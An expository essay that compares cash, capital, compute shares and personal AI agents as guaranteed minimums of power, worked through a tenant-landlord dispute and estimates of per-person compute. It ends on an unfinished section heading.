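# Universal basic compute and personal AI agents as guaranteed minimums of power

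## What a guaranteed minimum of power would be

A floor of power is a guaranteed minimum of the means to act, bargain and resist. People who expect AI to take over most paid work have proposed such floors, some alongside a guaranteed income and some in place of one. Universal basic compute, which Sam Altman of OpenAI has promoted, would give every person a share of the computing capacity that AI runs on. Universal basic agency would entitle every citizen to an AI agent of sufficient quality. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, call this idea promising but don't specify how good the agent would have to be. Both proposals respond to a worry about who will hold power. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies will hold it through very advanced AI, or people at large will. Supporters and critics disagree about whether a minimum share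 would shift any power or only give people more to consume.

### Compute, tokens, agents and models

Compute is the processing capacity of computer chips. AI companies need it to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and to run the finished model each time somebody uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes the necessary software and data centres in the term. Anyone who wants to distribute compute has to account for these too, because a chip alone is of little use to most people.

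Companies charge for the use of AI models by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word, and count both the tokens a user sends and those the model produces. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes this as the industry's standard way of charging. A government could therefore set an allowance of AI use in tokens, much as a phone contract includes a set number of gigabytes. But the number of tokens alone would not determine the allowance's value, because stronger models usually cost more per token, as Sharp and colleagues point out, and harder tasks use more tokens.

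An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act for its user as well as answer questions. A chatbot can tell a tenant what the law says about deposits, while an agent could also look up the tenancy, write to the landlord, follow up and file the claim, with little or no supervision. For this reason, Sharp and colleagues treat agents as delegates rather than tools, and conclude that somebody who runs a thousand agents resembles an employer with a workforce more than a person with a better computer. They also warn that access to a model is not enough to have a working agent, which also needs software around the model, connections to other systems, and a user who knows how to set it to work.

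Frontier developers are the few organisations that build the most capable AI systems, some of which they do not release. There are few of them largely because training is so expensive (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*). An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its internal numbers) anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can modify such a model without restriction. Its developer cannot recall the copies. Open weights give people access to the model, but running it still requires chips and someone with the skill to do it.

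### Cash, assets, compute or an agent

Suppose a tenant is in dispute with a company that owns several thousand flats. The company wants a steep rent increase and has not fixed a leak. Its AI agents answer tenants' messages, watch rents across the city, track late payments and draft notices, and it can run more of them whenever it likes. Some of this is already common. AI helps manage 16% of American apartments, according to Slashdot's *AI Now Helps Manage 16% of America's Apartments*, which relays reporting by the news site SFGate. At one 280-unit complex, AI handles everything from the first viewing to the lease and routine management afterwards. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a renter who just wanted help from a human. What could a government guarantee the tenant that would help in the dispute?

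With cash she can pay the rent increase, move out or hire a solicitor. Cash is the most flexible guarantee because it converts into all the others, which is a reason to prefer it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the debate to the old one about food stamps, over why the state should choose for people what they could buy for themselves. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots able to do the work that people do.) The paper gives some reasons why the state might choose for them. People may save too little, and the state can provide some things more cheaply in bulk. Widely spread ownership might also protect people other than the owners, by making it harder for the very rich to steer politics in their favour. But if every tenant receives the same payment and flats are scarce, some of the payment will probably go to landlords as rent.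 A fixed sum also matters less as the economy grows, as Growiec and colleagues note, unless the law ties it to something that grows too.

Universal basic capital would give everyone a share in income-bearing assets, such as company stock, and that share would grow with the capital behind it. Its value would depend on what becomes scarce. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, once AI can do every essential task, physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the bottleneck, and its share of all income climbs towards 100% while the shares of human work and AI software fall towards zero. The model leaves market power unspecified, so it gives a direction but no dates or amounts. It does suggest that owning the machines would be worth more than a right to use the software.

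Stock can carry votes as well as dividends. If the tenant held voting shares in the landlord's company, she could vote against its directors, which no amount of basic income would let her do. But she would be one small shareholder among very many, and she would need the leak fixed before the annual meeting. She probably could not sell the shares to pay a solicitor either. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, because the scheme would then stop reducing inequality.

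A share of compute can be used to produce things. In CoinDesk's (2024) summary of Altman's proposal, its owner could use it, resell it or donate it. Reselling it is another way of receiving cash. A tenant who uses her share can run models of her choice, including open-weight ones, and several agents at once. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved performance, especially on harder tasks, although agents that are too similar soon add little. Tenants in one block could pool their shares and have agents go through every lease and repair record in the building, which might take more compute than any single share provides. Somebody would still have to pick the model, set up the software and know what to look for.

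An agent comes with more of that work already done. It is the only one of the four guarantees that does the tenant's work for her: it can read the lease, keep a dated record of the leak, collect comparable rents and answer the landlord's agents at any hour. Proposals for an advocate agent, which would represent one person's interests to companies, the state and other agents, build on this ability. But she cannot sell the agent, it gives her neither food nor a vote, and somebody else decides how good it is. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few other resources to rely on agents most, which would leave them most exposed to poor quality and interruptions in service.

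Two British cases, in which tenants used ordinary AI tools rather than advocate agents, show how much the outcome depends on outside conditions such as the law. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London renter who faced an increase of £17.92 a month. He looked up similar properties on a listings site and had an AI model draft his challenge. The tribunal rejected the increase and cut his existing rent by about $279 a month. A new law had helped him by making challenges less risky. Before it, the tribunal could leave a tenant with a higher rent, and the landlord could legally retaliate.

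The other tenant went to a housing clinic at the University of Sussex with nine legal grounds for complaint that showed signs of AI advice. Bouzekrai (2026), a law student, describes the case in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* and reports that only one of the nine was feasible, a claim over the deposit. Bouzekrai concludes that tenants have gained legal information while landlords still have the legal strategy. Two anecdotes don't show how often AI helps. But the London renter had a narrow question, public evidence and a safe place to take it, whereas the client in Sussex needed somebody to tell her which eight claims to drop. A better agent might do that too, but it could not have brought about the change in the law.

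### Why an income might not be enough

Wages give people money to spend, and the work that earns them gives people leverage because they can refuse to do it. Employers and governments that needed the work therefore had a reason to keep workers reasonably content. Trammell and Ho argue that industry drew people into cities and made it worthwhile to teach them to read, and that both changes made it easier for large groups to strike if they had no political voice. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population, and that its unwritten bargain may fail once that need is gone.

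A basic income would replace the wages from a lost job but not the leverage that came with it. Suppose the tenant has lost her job to AI and lives on a monthly payment from the state. She can still put pressure on the landlord by withholding rent, at some risk, but she has nothing comparable to withhold from the state. If a new government cuts the payment by a third, she can vote against that government at the next election, but by then the landlord's agents will have flagged her arrears.

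As an extreme illustration of how to restore people's leverage, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a piece of valuable equipment and a switch to shut it down, so that people could withhold capital as strikers withhold labour. They warn that a badly designed version would be immensely risky, and they doubt that the outlook is so bleak without one. Nearly every rich country already pays large sums to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour the market does not value highly, and such payments need not stop. The case for a guaranteed minimum of power therefore requires only that people would be safer with something of their own to fall back on, not that a basic income is bound to fail.

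### Four tests

Whether a guarantee would give someone a minimum of power depends on whether she can use what it provides to do more, bargain better and defend herself, and whether she can keep it when its suppliers would prefer to withdraw it.

Letting people do more is the easiest of these tests to meet. A tenant with an agent can find out in seconds that her landlord had thirty days to protect her deposit. Before, she could not have found this out, or would have had to pay for advice. But an agent that plans her holidays also lets her do more. A guarantee that met only this test would be a consumer benefit, possibly a large one.

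A tenant bargains better only if she ends up with terms that the landlord would not otherwise have given. That depends largely on her outside option, meaning what she gets if there is no deal. An agent can improve that option by finding her an affordable flat nearby, or by making a tribunal claim cheap enough for the landlord to take seriously. Writing a polite email for her does not improve it. She also needs a way to make the landlord keep the deal. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) describes the case of Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina who owed $4,000 in rent. Emails from the leasing office gave her until November 30 to pay, but days later she received an eviction notice. The leasing office said that its AI agent had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. Mack went to court to reverse the eviction and was living in a hotel in the meantime.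 She had won better terms on paper but had no way to hold the landlord to them before she lost her home.

That shortfall falls under the third test, defensive capacity, which is the ability to prevent or undo harm that a stronger party tries to impose. Bargaining works when both sides want a deal, but a landlord who wants the flat empty doesn't want one, so the tenant needs to be able to stop the eviction or reverse it quickly enough to matter. Her own resources can help, but so can courts, tenants' unions and the law, and it takes some care to tell how much of her safety comes from the guarantee.

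Somebody could take away each of these guarantees. A legislature can cut a cash payment or rewrite the rules on shares, though shares at least come with a legal title. A company that runs a data centre can cut off compute, and whoever hosts the tenant's agent can change, ration or end it. If her landlord is a big customer of the firm that supplies the agent, it may work well until she uses it to organise a rent strike, and then the firm may restrict it. An open-weight model on a machine she owns would be harder to take from her, but it would be weaker and more trouble to run.

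All four tests also leave open whether to measure the minimum against what a person needs or against what the strongest have. Sharp and colleagues use the first measure in describing universal basic agency, so an agent of sufficient quality is enough, even if others run more and better agents. But a minimum can rise every year while the gap to the top grows faster. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power behind frontier AI doubles every six months. Even if a government doubled everyone's compute every year, after three years each person would have eight times as much as at the start, and the frontier would have sixty-four times as much. Each person's compute relative to the frontier would have fallen to an eighth of what it was. For some purposes this would not matter. A tenant whose case rests on five comparable rents needs an agent good enough to find them,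 however many agents the landlord runs. But if she has to negotiate a figure with those agents, or spot a trap they wrote into a forty-page lease, she may need an agent nearly as good as theirs.

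## Universal basic compute: a share of computing capacity for each person

### Where the idea comes from

Sam Altman floated universal basic compute in May 2024, in an interview on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four technology investors. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* has a transcript of the passage. Altman said money would solve some problems, but he wondered whether everyone might instead get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a model OpenAI had yet to build. People could use the slice, resell it or give it to cancer researchers, and they would own part of the productivity. He was thinking aloud, and he didn't say how big the slice would be or who would pay for it. Earlier in the interview, he had said he wanted many people to have the technology because he would rather have them invent the future with cheap tools than have an AGI invent it and shower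 the results on them.

Altman returned to the idea in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong, and that OpenAI was open to odd ideas such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He added that driving down the cost of AI as far as possible might have the same effect. The two remedies are in tension, because an allowance of compute is valuable only while compute is scarce. If AI became too cheap to meter, as Altman told the *All-In* hosts he expected for a fairly high level of intelligence, people would hardly need an allowance. By March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was describing another arrangement, in which people would buy intelligence from companies as a utility, like water or electricity.

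His later statements are more about ownership than use. In July 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that he wanted an ownership share in whatever AI creates, because the share would grow in value (quoted in Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). In the same conversation he imagined dividing part of the world's yearly output of tokens equally among all people, who could sell their tokens or pool them. In spring 2026 he told *The Atlantic* that he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once did. JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* quotes him as more interested in "collective ownership", which he said could be in compute or equities.

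Altman had earlier helped fund a trial by the non-profit OpenResearch, which paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group and spent more on basics such as food and rent.

OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 moved toward universal basic capital, in which people own equities. Universal basic compute has fewer advocates. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind has suggested compute credits to give everyone an AI representative, but most technology executives who expect mass unemployment want to hand out money. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, discusses Altman alongside Dario Amodei, who would fund a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains, and Elon Musk, who predicts a "universal high income". Altman seems to want something other than cash payments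 partly for political reasons, because he worries about control by a few. He repeated this concern in an August 2026 interview (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026).

### The case for sharing the resource itself

A person's fixed share of computing capacity would provide more compute as total capacity grew, without a vote, whereas a legislature has to keep raising a basic income. If AI comes to do most of the work, output will depend on compute roughly as it once depended on labour, so a person with a share of the compute will hold a share of what produces everything else. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, chips and robots likewise end up earning nearly all income.

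The holder can also use the share directly. If the tenant with the leaking flat has only cash, she must buy AI at a price that depends on what her landlord, his lawyers and everyone else will pay. A share gives her some AI whatever the price, much as a vegetable plot gave families a little food even when bread became expensive.

A right to use compute, however, is much weaker than ownership of land. The owner of a chip decides what runs on it and can sell it or borrow against it. Someone with an allowance has a claim on a service, which is only as secure as the law or contract behind it. Altman's "slice" could mean ownership or an allowance, and most of the idea's value depends on details he left open.

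### What each person would get

Each person's share could be a number of chip-hours, meaning hours on a certain kind of chip. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their rated operations per second. Recipients would choose and set up their own models.

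Tokens are easier to use but also easier to water down, because a supplier who owes someone a million tokens saves money by producing them with a smaller model. A fixed fraction of total capacity would need to be converted into one of these units before a person could use it, and somebody would have to know the total. Chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales, and the ranges on most of Epoch AI's own estimates span a factor of about two. A law that indexed people's shares to total capacity would have to force companies to report their capacity.

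The unit can matter a lot even within a single year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of only 2.6. The average H100-equivalent therefore did about three quarters more agent work at the end of the year than at the start. Somebody with a fixed number of H100-equivalent hours would have gained from this, unlike somebody with a fixed number of tokens.

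How much agent time each person's share provides depends on which model it runs. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Divided equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, that is 6 to 29 minutes a day of a top agent, or five and a half hours of one running on DeepSeek. A scheme that gives people tokens could include the best models on sale, but one that gives them chip-hours would in practice be limited to open-weight models, since nobody can run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on a rented chip without the company's consent.

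There are few candidates to supply the shares. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Governments could buy capacity from these companies, require them to set some aside, or build their own data centres. Households could in principle own the machines themselves, but Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI*, reports that Altman sees no sense in people running models on their own computers at home. His version would therefore give people a claim on somebody else's data centre, quite possibly one that OpenAI rents. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in the state guaranteeing everybody some, which doesn't make the idea wrong but is a reason to read the terms of supply closely.

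Geography further limits the choice of supplier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If the machines now running are distributed the same way, a national scheme could give each American about 17 times the world average. That is roughly 75 times what governments could give the average person outside the United States and China from machines on their own soil. A scheme for everyone on Earth, which is what Altman describes, would require American companies to serve billions of people abroad and successive American governments to keep allowing it.

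### One person's share, worked out

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if it takes six. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, children included, 16 million chips would be one for about every 520 people, which gives each person about 2 minutes and 47 seconds of chip time a day.

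To turn the chip time into tokens takes several more assumptions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the total supply, could serve Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. The result ranges from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to read for each answer. Suppose that all other chips are as efficient for their computing power, that four fifths of the chips sold are running, and that they do nothing but answer requests day and night. The world total is then twice the Blackwell figure. Suppose also that a working agent writes 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI considers acceptable. An equal share then looks like this:

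| Tokens read per 1,000 tokens written | Tokens written per person per day | Agent time per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 416,000 | 3 hours 18 minutes |
| 25,000 (typical for a coding agent) | 125,000 | 1 hour |
| 128,000 (long agent sessions) | 10,400 | 5 minutes |

The middle row is probably the best guide to ordinary agent work. An hour a day is enough to keep a tenant's paperwork in order and answer her landlord's emails, but some people already use much more. The average Meta employee uses about eight times as much, or 1 million output tokens a day, according to Epoch AI's figures, and some Apple engineers reportedly have a daily limit of $300, which would buy 200 times as much from Kimi K2.6.

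The hour a day is an upper limit for the end of 2025, because providing it would take every AI chip in the world, including those that train new models, recommend videos and run existing subscriptions. A scheme that set aside a tenth of that capacity would give each person six minutes a day. But Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held through 2026, the shares are now roughly three times as large. Kimi K2.6 was well behind the best models in May 2026, and a stronger model would probably use up the share faster.

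Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, a single frontier developer, had the use of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That equals the full shares of about 900 million people. If a scheme distributed a tenth of the world's capacity, everyone's shares together would total 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI's estimated capacity.

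On the assumptions of the middle row, OpenAI could run about 37 million agents around the clock if it used all its compute for them. About half its compute went to research and training in 2025, so 19 million is more realistic. These numbers are rough. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which converts tokens into human-equivalent work, gave OpenAI about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. But the comparison in chips does not depend on how many tokens an agent needs, and even at the low end of the range, OpenAI has as much compute as 650 million people would get if all compute were divided equally.

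### A fixed allowance shrinks beside the total

Suppose a government sets aside a tenth of capacity and fixes each person's allowance in law at 12,500 tokens a day, the six minutes from above. If total capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the allowance's share of the total is 1/*g*^*t* of what it was originally. With *g* at 3.3, it falls to 30% of its original share after one year, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. By then, total capacity has grown 36-fold, but the tenant still gets 12,500 tokens a day.

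If the law had instead fixed the fraction at a tenth, her share of the total would have stayed the same, and after three years she would have about 450,000 tokens a day, or more than three and a half hours of agent time. This assumes that population and the number of tokens per chip don't change.

A fixed allowance might still become more useful in absolute terms as models improve. With next year's 12,500 tokens, her agent will probably write a better complaint about the leak than with this year's. Her relative share also matters in a contest with the landlord's agents, though her disadvantage in quality may be smaller than the gap in compute. According to Altman's essay, a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. If so, having a tenth of the landlord's compute would put her agent one step behind in quality, not make it nine tenths less capable,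 though the landlord could still run ten times as many agents.

Indexing people's share to total capacity also doesn't keep them level with the leading companies. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so a fixed fraction of the total would have shrunk by about a quarter relative to OpenAI's compute that year. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep outgrowing the total at that rate. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. A law that reserved a tenth of the world's compute for the public would at least cap their share at 90%.

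This growth may slow. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a slower pace than in 2023. But growth at the leading companies showed no sign of stopping in 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Whatever the exact rate, a legislature that revises the number of tokens every few years will always lag behind this growth.

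### Why not give cash?

If people can sell their shares, many will. Someone behind on rent, for example, needs the money more than an AI agent. The most likely buyers are those who value compute most, which today means AI companies and their large customers. The compute would then end up about where it would have without the policy, and the public would receive payments. This is a basic income funded by a tax on compute, except that its size depends on the price of compute.

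It would also be very small. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to press reports, and its fleet that year averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents, so each cost about $15,000 for the year. At that rate, an equal share of all the world's AI compute would rent for about $30 a year per person. If only a tenth of capacity were distributed, each share would rent for $3. A scheme that divided all the AI compute in the United States among Americans alone would pay each of them about $500 a year.

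The same share looks more valuable when priced as finished tokens. At the prices Epoch AI uses for Kimi K2.6, an hour of agent work costs about $1.50, including the text the model reads, so an hour a day would cost about $550 a year. The gap is wide partly because the calculation assumes every chip is busy all day, which no company achieves, and partly because token buyers pay for more than chips. The gap still matters for the design, because a person who sells raw chip time gets the wholesale price, while one who gives up tokens she would otherwise have bought loses the retail price. If billions of people tried to sell their tokens at once, the retail price would fall.

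The price of compute could rise or fall. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the cost of any earlier transformative technology, which is good for users but bad for anyone who hopes to live off reselling their share. Yet the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, because demand grew faster than supply. The share's money value is also likely to grow more slowly than the amount of compute. In 2025 the world's stock of compute tripled, while the largest cloud companies' capital spending rose by about 70%. A family cannot easily budget around such an uncertain income. Some would sell years of future shares for a lump sum, as many Russians did in the early 1990s when they sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply for cash.

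A ban on sales would prevent that but create other problems. People who want food or a solicitor would get an agent instead, and those who have no use for an agent would get nothing. The supplier would presumably keep any unused compute. The ban would also be hard to enforce. If the tenant has her agent translate a stranger's document and charges a fee, she is doing ordinary freelance work. If she does this for the same company every night, following instructions the company writes, she is in effect reselling her tokens. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to monitor what people do with their agents, which is at odds with the aim of giving them more power.

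Whether to allow sales therefore depends on what the share is for. If it is wealth, people should be free to sell it, and cash or company stock would be simpler. If it is meant to secure a minimum of power, there is a precedent for banning sales. Democracies do not let people sell their votes, because a vote also protects people other than the voter, and because a market would concentrate votes among those who already have the most. The case for a ban is less clear for compute, because most of what a person would do with an hour of agent time affects nobody else, whereas a vote has almost no use outside elections.

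### Where cash might fail

Money cannot always buy access to AI, though the argument for cash assumes it can. When demand exceeds capacity, companies may limit use rather than raise prices. Anthropic, for example, has cut its users' quotas at peak hours. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, developers attribute rate limits and blocks on third-party tools to a shortage of compute. Rough indicators from Epoch AI suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of a given size is growing 3.4-fold. If that continues, Epoch AI expects the largest models to be expensive and everyday users to shift to smaller ones, though it also expects the smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best.

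A guaranteed share would help in such a shortage if it came with a legal right to priority. The tenant's agent would then keep working on the afternoon her reply to the tribunal is due, even when paying customers have hit their limits. Without that right, the supplier could choose when to honour her share. The share also protects her against price rises. If tokens triple in price, a cash payment buys a third as many, but her share stays the same. A government could provide most of this protection by tying the cash payment to the price of tokens. Cash does not help where a company decides who may use a model at all, and a share helps only if it covers that model.

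The other reply to the cash objection is that people could pool their shares. If a scheme distributed a tenth of world capacity, a tenants' union with 10,000 members could combine their six minutes each into 1,000 hours of agent work a day, enough to run about forty agents around the clock. The agents could check every rent increase in the city against comparable flats and prepare hundreds of claims in the same format. However, a landlord could buy the same amount of work for about $1,500 a day, a small expense for a company with several thousand flats.

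The union could also pool cash, and 15 cents a day from each member would buy the same forty agents. But people seldom give even small sums, because they have other uses for the money and can benefit from the union's work without contributing. If members can't sell their compute, one who won't use her six minutes today loses nothing by giving them away, so donating might take only a default setting that sends unused time to a group she has chosen. This is the best argument for a ban on sales, but it depends on a distinction between giving and selling that would be hard to police. Her landlord could offer ten dollars off the rent to every tenant who donates unused compute to the building's "community programme", which the landlord runs.

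## An AI representative for every person

The tenant with the leaking flat wants the leak fixed, a rent she can afford, and someone competent to handle both. Chip time by itself is no use to her. Rich people already have lawyers and assistants who do this kind of work without step-by-step instructions. Some proposals would therefore guarantee everyone a software equivalent and treat compute as one of its running costs.

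The argument for giving everyone an AI representative is that people without much money or time often lose disputes because they never make their case. Finding out whether they have one would take days, and a lawyer would cost more than they stand to win. A company that rents out several thousand flats can spread the cost of a lawyer over all of them and count on most tenants to give up. Giving each tenant an agent that costs pennies would remove much of that advantage, even if the company had better agents, because the company would have to answer claims it used to ignore. If this is right, having a mediocre representative instead of none matters more than upgrading a mediocre one to an excellent one.

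### Deals that cost too much to make

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) gives the fullest account of what a society of such representatives might look like. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay is about externalities, the costs that people impose on others who have no say, such as noise or fumes. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that externalities are the norm in any economy where people have imperfect information, and governments have generally regulated them. Krier objects that officials can't know what an hour of quiet is worth to a particular household, so their rules treat trivial and serious harms alike.

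His alternative comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a bar owner could earn an extra $80 by staying open late one night. The woman upstairs has a legal right to quiet, but she would give up a night's sleep for $50. If the owner pays her $65, both gain, and no official has to decide whether late opening is a good thing. If late opening would earn only $30, the owner won't offer enough and she gets her sleep. Coase saw that such deals rarely happen, because the two sides must first find each other, then agree on terms, then make sure that each keeps to them. If this takes $40 worth of their time, it exceeds the $30 they would gain between them from the deal. Economists call these expenses transaction costs.

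An advocate agent could reduce all three. It would learn its user's preferences from conversation and her choices, in enough detail to know that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. The bar's agent could find everyone within earshot, make each of their agents an offer and settle in seconds. For enforcement, Krier suggests reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have done what they promised. He still wants courts to back these up, because somebody has to deal with a company that refuses to pay.

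In Krier's main example, a family has a child with asthma. Their agent posts a high price for diesel vehicles that want to use the street, and a delivery lorry's agent works out whether it is cheaper to pay or to go round. A neighbour in labour passes free on the way to hospital. Krier doesn't want every question to go to the highest bidder, so he adds a second procedure in which each person's agent has an equal vote. He says people should vote on the character of a neighbourhood, but in his example a few paragraphs later, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building buys the residents' consent. It would often be unclear which procedure applies, and the rich would have good reason to prefer the one with prices.

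### Ten thousand residents and a factory

Krier observes that a polluter is more likely to build in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even when the harm would be greater in the favela, because a single person in a poor neighbourhood has little bargaining power and organising is difficult. In his hypothetical example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the AI agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for everybody's consent.

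A hypothetical example shows why this might work. Suppose the extra emissions are worth $8 million to the factory, and each of 10,000 residents would accept them for $500. A deal could then leave the two sides $3 million better off in total. But if it costs $400 to find, advise and sign up each resident, organising them costs $4 million, which is more than the deal would gain, so nobody tries. If agents do the same work for $2 per resident, the total is only $20,000. Negotiating together also means the factory can't approach the most desperate residents first and settle cheaply, so the price could end up well above $500 each.

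The hard part is getting residents to give honest figures. A resident who knows that the factory needs everyone's consent can demand a very large payment. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least she would accept, software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and all members receive the same payment. He argues that members then do best by being honest, because a member who inflates her figure might prevent the deal and wouldn't raise her payment.

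Whether a member gains by overstating her figure depends on the club's rules. If everyone must agree, the member with the highest figure sets the payment for all, so she gains by padding it. If a majority can accept the factory's offer, nobody gains by lying, but the neighbours can outvote the family with the asthmatic child, who would need $5,000, and leave them with a few hundred. Krier also suggests that people who name absurd prices could lose voting weight or pay a tax on whatever value they claim, and that a group that blocks a project could owe compensation to those who would have gained from it. Poor residents who turned away a factory that had promised jobs might then owe a lot of money.

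### Who holds the rights at the start

The factory pays the residents because it needs their consent. Suppose instead that the law lets it emit as much as it likes, and residents who want clean air have to pay it to stop. The same 10,000 people have the same agents, but each can afford at most $200, so together they offer $2 million and the factory refuses. The air is the same as under the other law, but the residents are at least $5 million poorer, and better agents would not get them that money. The law can also determine whether the factory pollutes at all. If the emissions were worth only $4 million to the factory, residents with a right to clean air would ask for $5 million and the factory would drop its plan. Without that right, they would offer $2 million and the factory would go ahead.

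Easy bargaining therefore does not settle who ends up with what, which is a serious problem for the hope that agents will provide a minimum of power. The tenant's agent might discover in an afternoon that forty of her neighbours also have leaks. Together, these households can put real pressure on the landlord if the law lets them withhold rent until the landlord carries out repairs. But if the law lets the landlord evict anyone who complains, they have nothing to trade, even after their agents have organised them.

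Krier accepts that the initial allocation of rights matters. He calls it "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and points out that a poor farmer may sell a rich factory the right to pollute simply because he needs cash now. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, so whoever starts with the right usually keeps it. But Krier argues that nobody has to allocate rights from scratch. Centuries of court decisions have already established many of them, and he thinks we should start there and use democratic politics to make any changes needed. He admits that democratic institutions are slow and often captured, but he expects agents to improve these too. Citizens' agents could take part in deliberation all year round and delegate particular subjects to people their users trust.

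This is a reasonable answer in a country where the law already gives people something to bargain with. The London renter who beat his landlord at the tribunal had a new statute behind him, and AI made it easy to use. The answer is less convincing for people who have few rights. They would need political power to obtain better ones, and the agents were supposed to be a source of that power. Better deliberation helps only if those who benefit from the present rules accept its results. Krier acknowledges that no outside authority can hold a sovereign to its bargains, and he relies on public prices and automated auditing to discourage sovereigns from breaking them.

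### Paying for everybody's agent

Krier doesn't expect inequality between agents to be a lasting problem. He says work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in compute tomorrow, and that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than yours. The phone comparison is somewhat weak, because a billionaire might gain a great deal from running a thousand agents, unlike carrying a thousand phones.

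Until costs fall, Krier suggests that governments or philanthropies provide baseline agents for people on low incomes, much as public defenders represent those who can't afford a lawyer. He also considers an agent voucher, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, which would let people choose among competing suppliers. The voucher would cover uses such as legal representation, health decisions and dealings with the government, but not a dispute over a parking space. Krier acknowledges that somebody would have to decide which uses are essential, and he argues for most of the essay that central planners make such decisions badly. He therefore also considers compute credits that people could spend as they like. He ends up favouring a universal basic compute allocation for personal use, plus extra support for the democratic and legal functions in which the constitution guarantees equal participation.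 He would consider a legal "right to an agent" where the market still leaves people without an advocate.

The public defender is a more demanding model than Krier suggests. American law guarantees a lawyer to poor defendants who face prison, but in most places not to tenants who face eviction, so the scope of the right matters as much as its existence. A public defender also works in a court where the prosecutor has to take part and the judge has to listen. The tenant's landlord, however, may accept messages only through its own app and ignore other people's agents. In that case, her right to an agent is worth little unless the landlord has a duty to deal with that agent.

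### How agents would change markets

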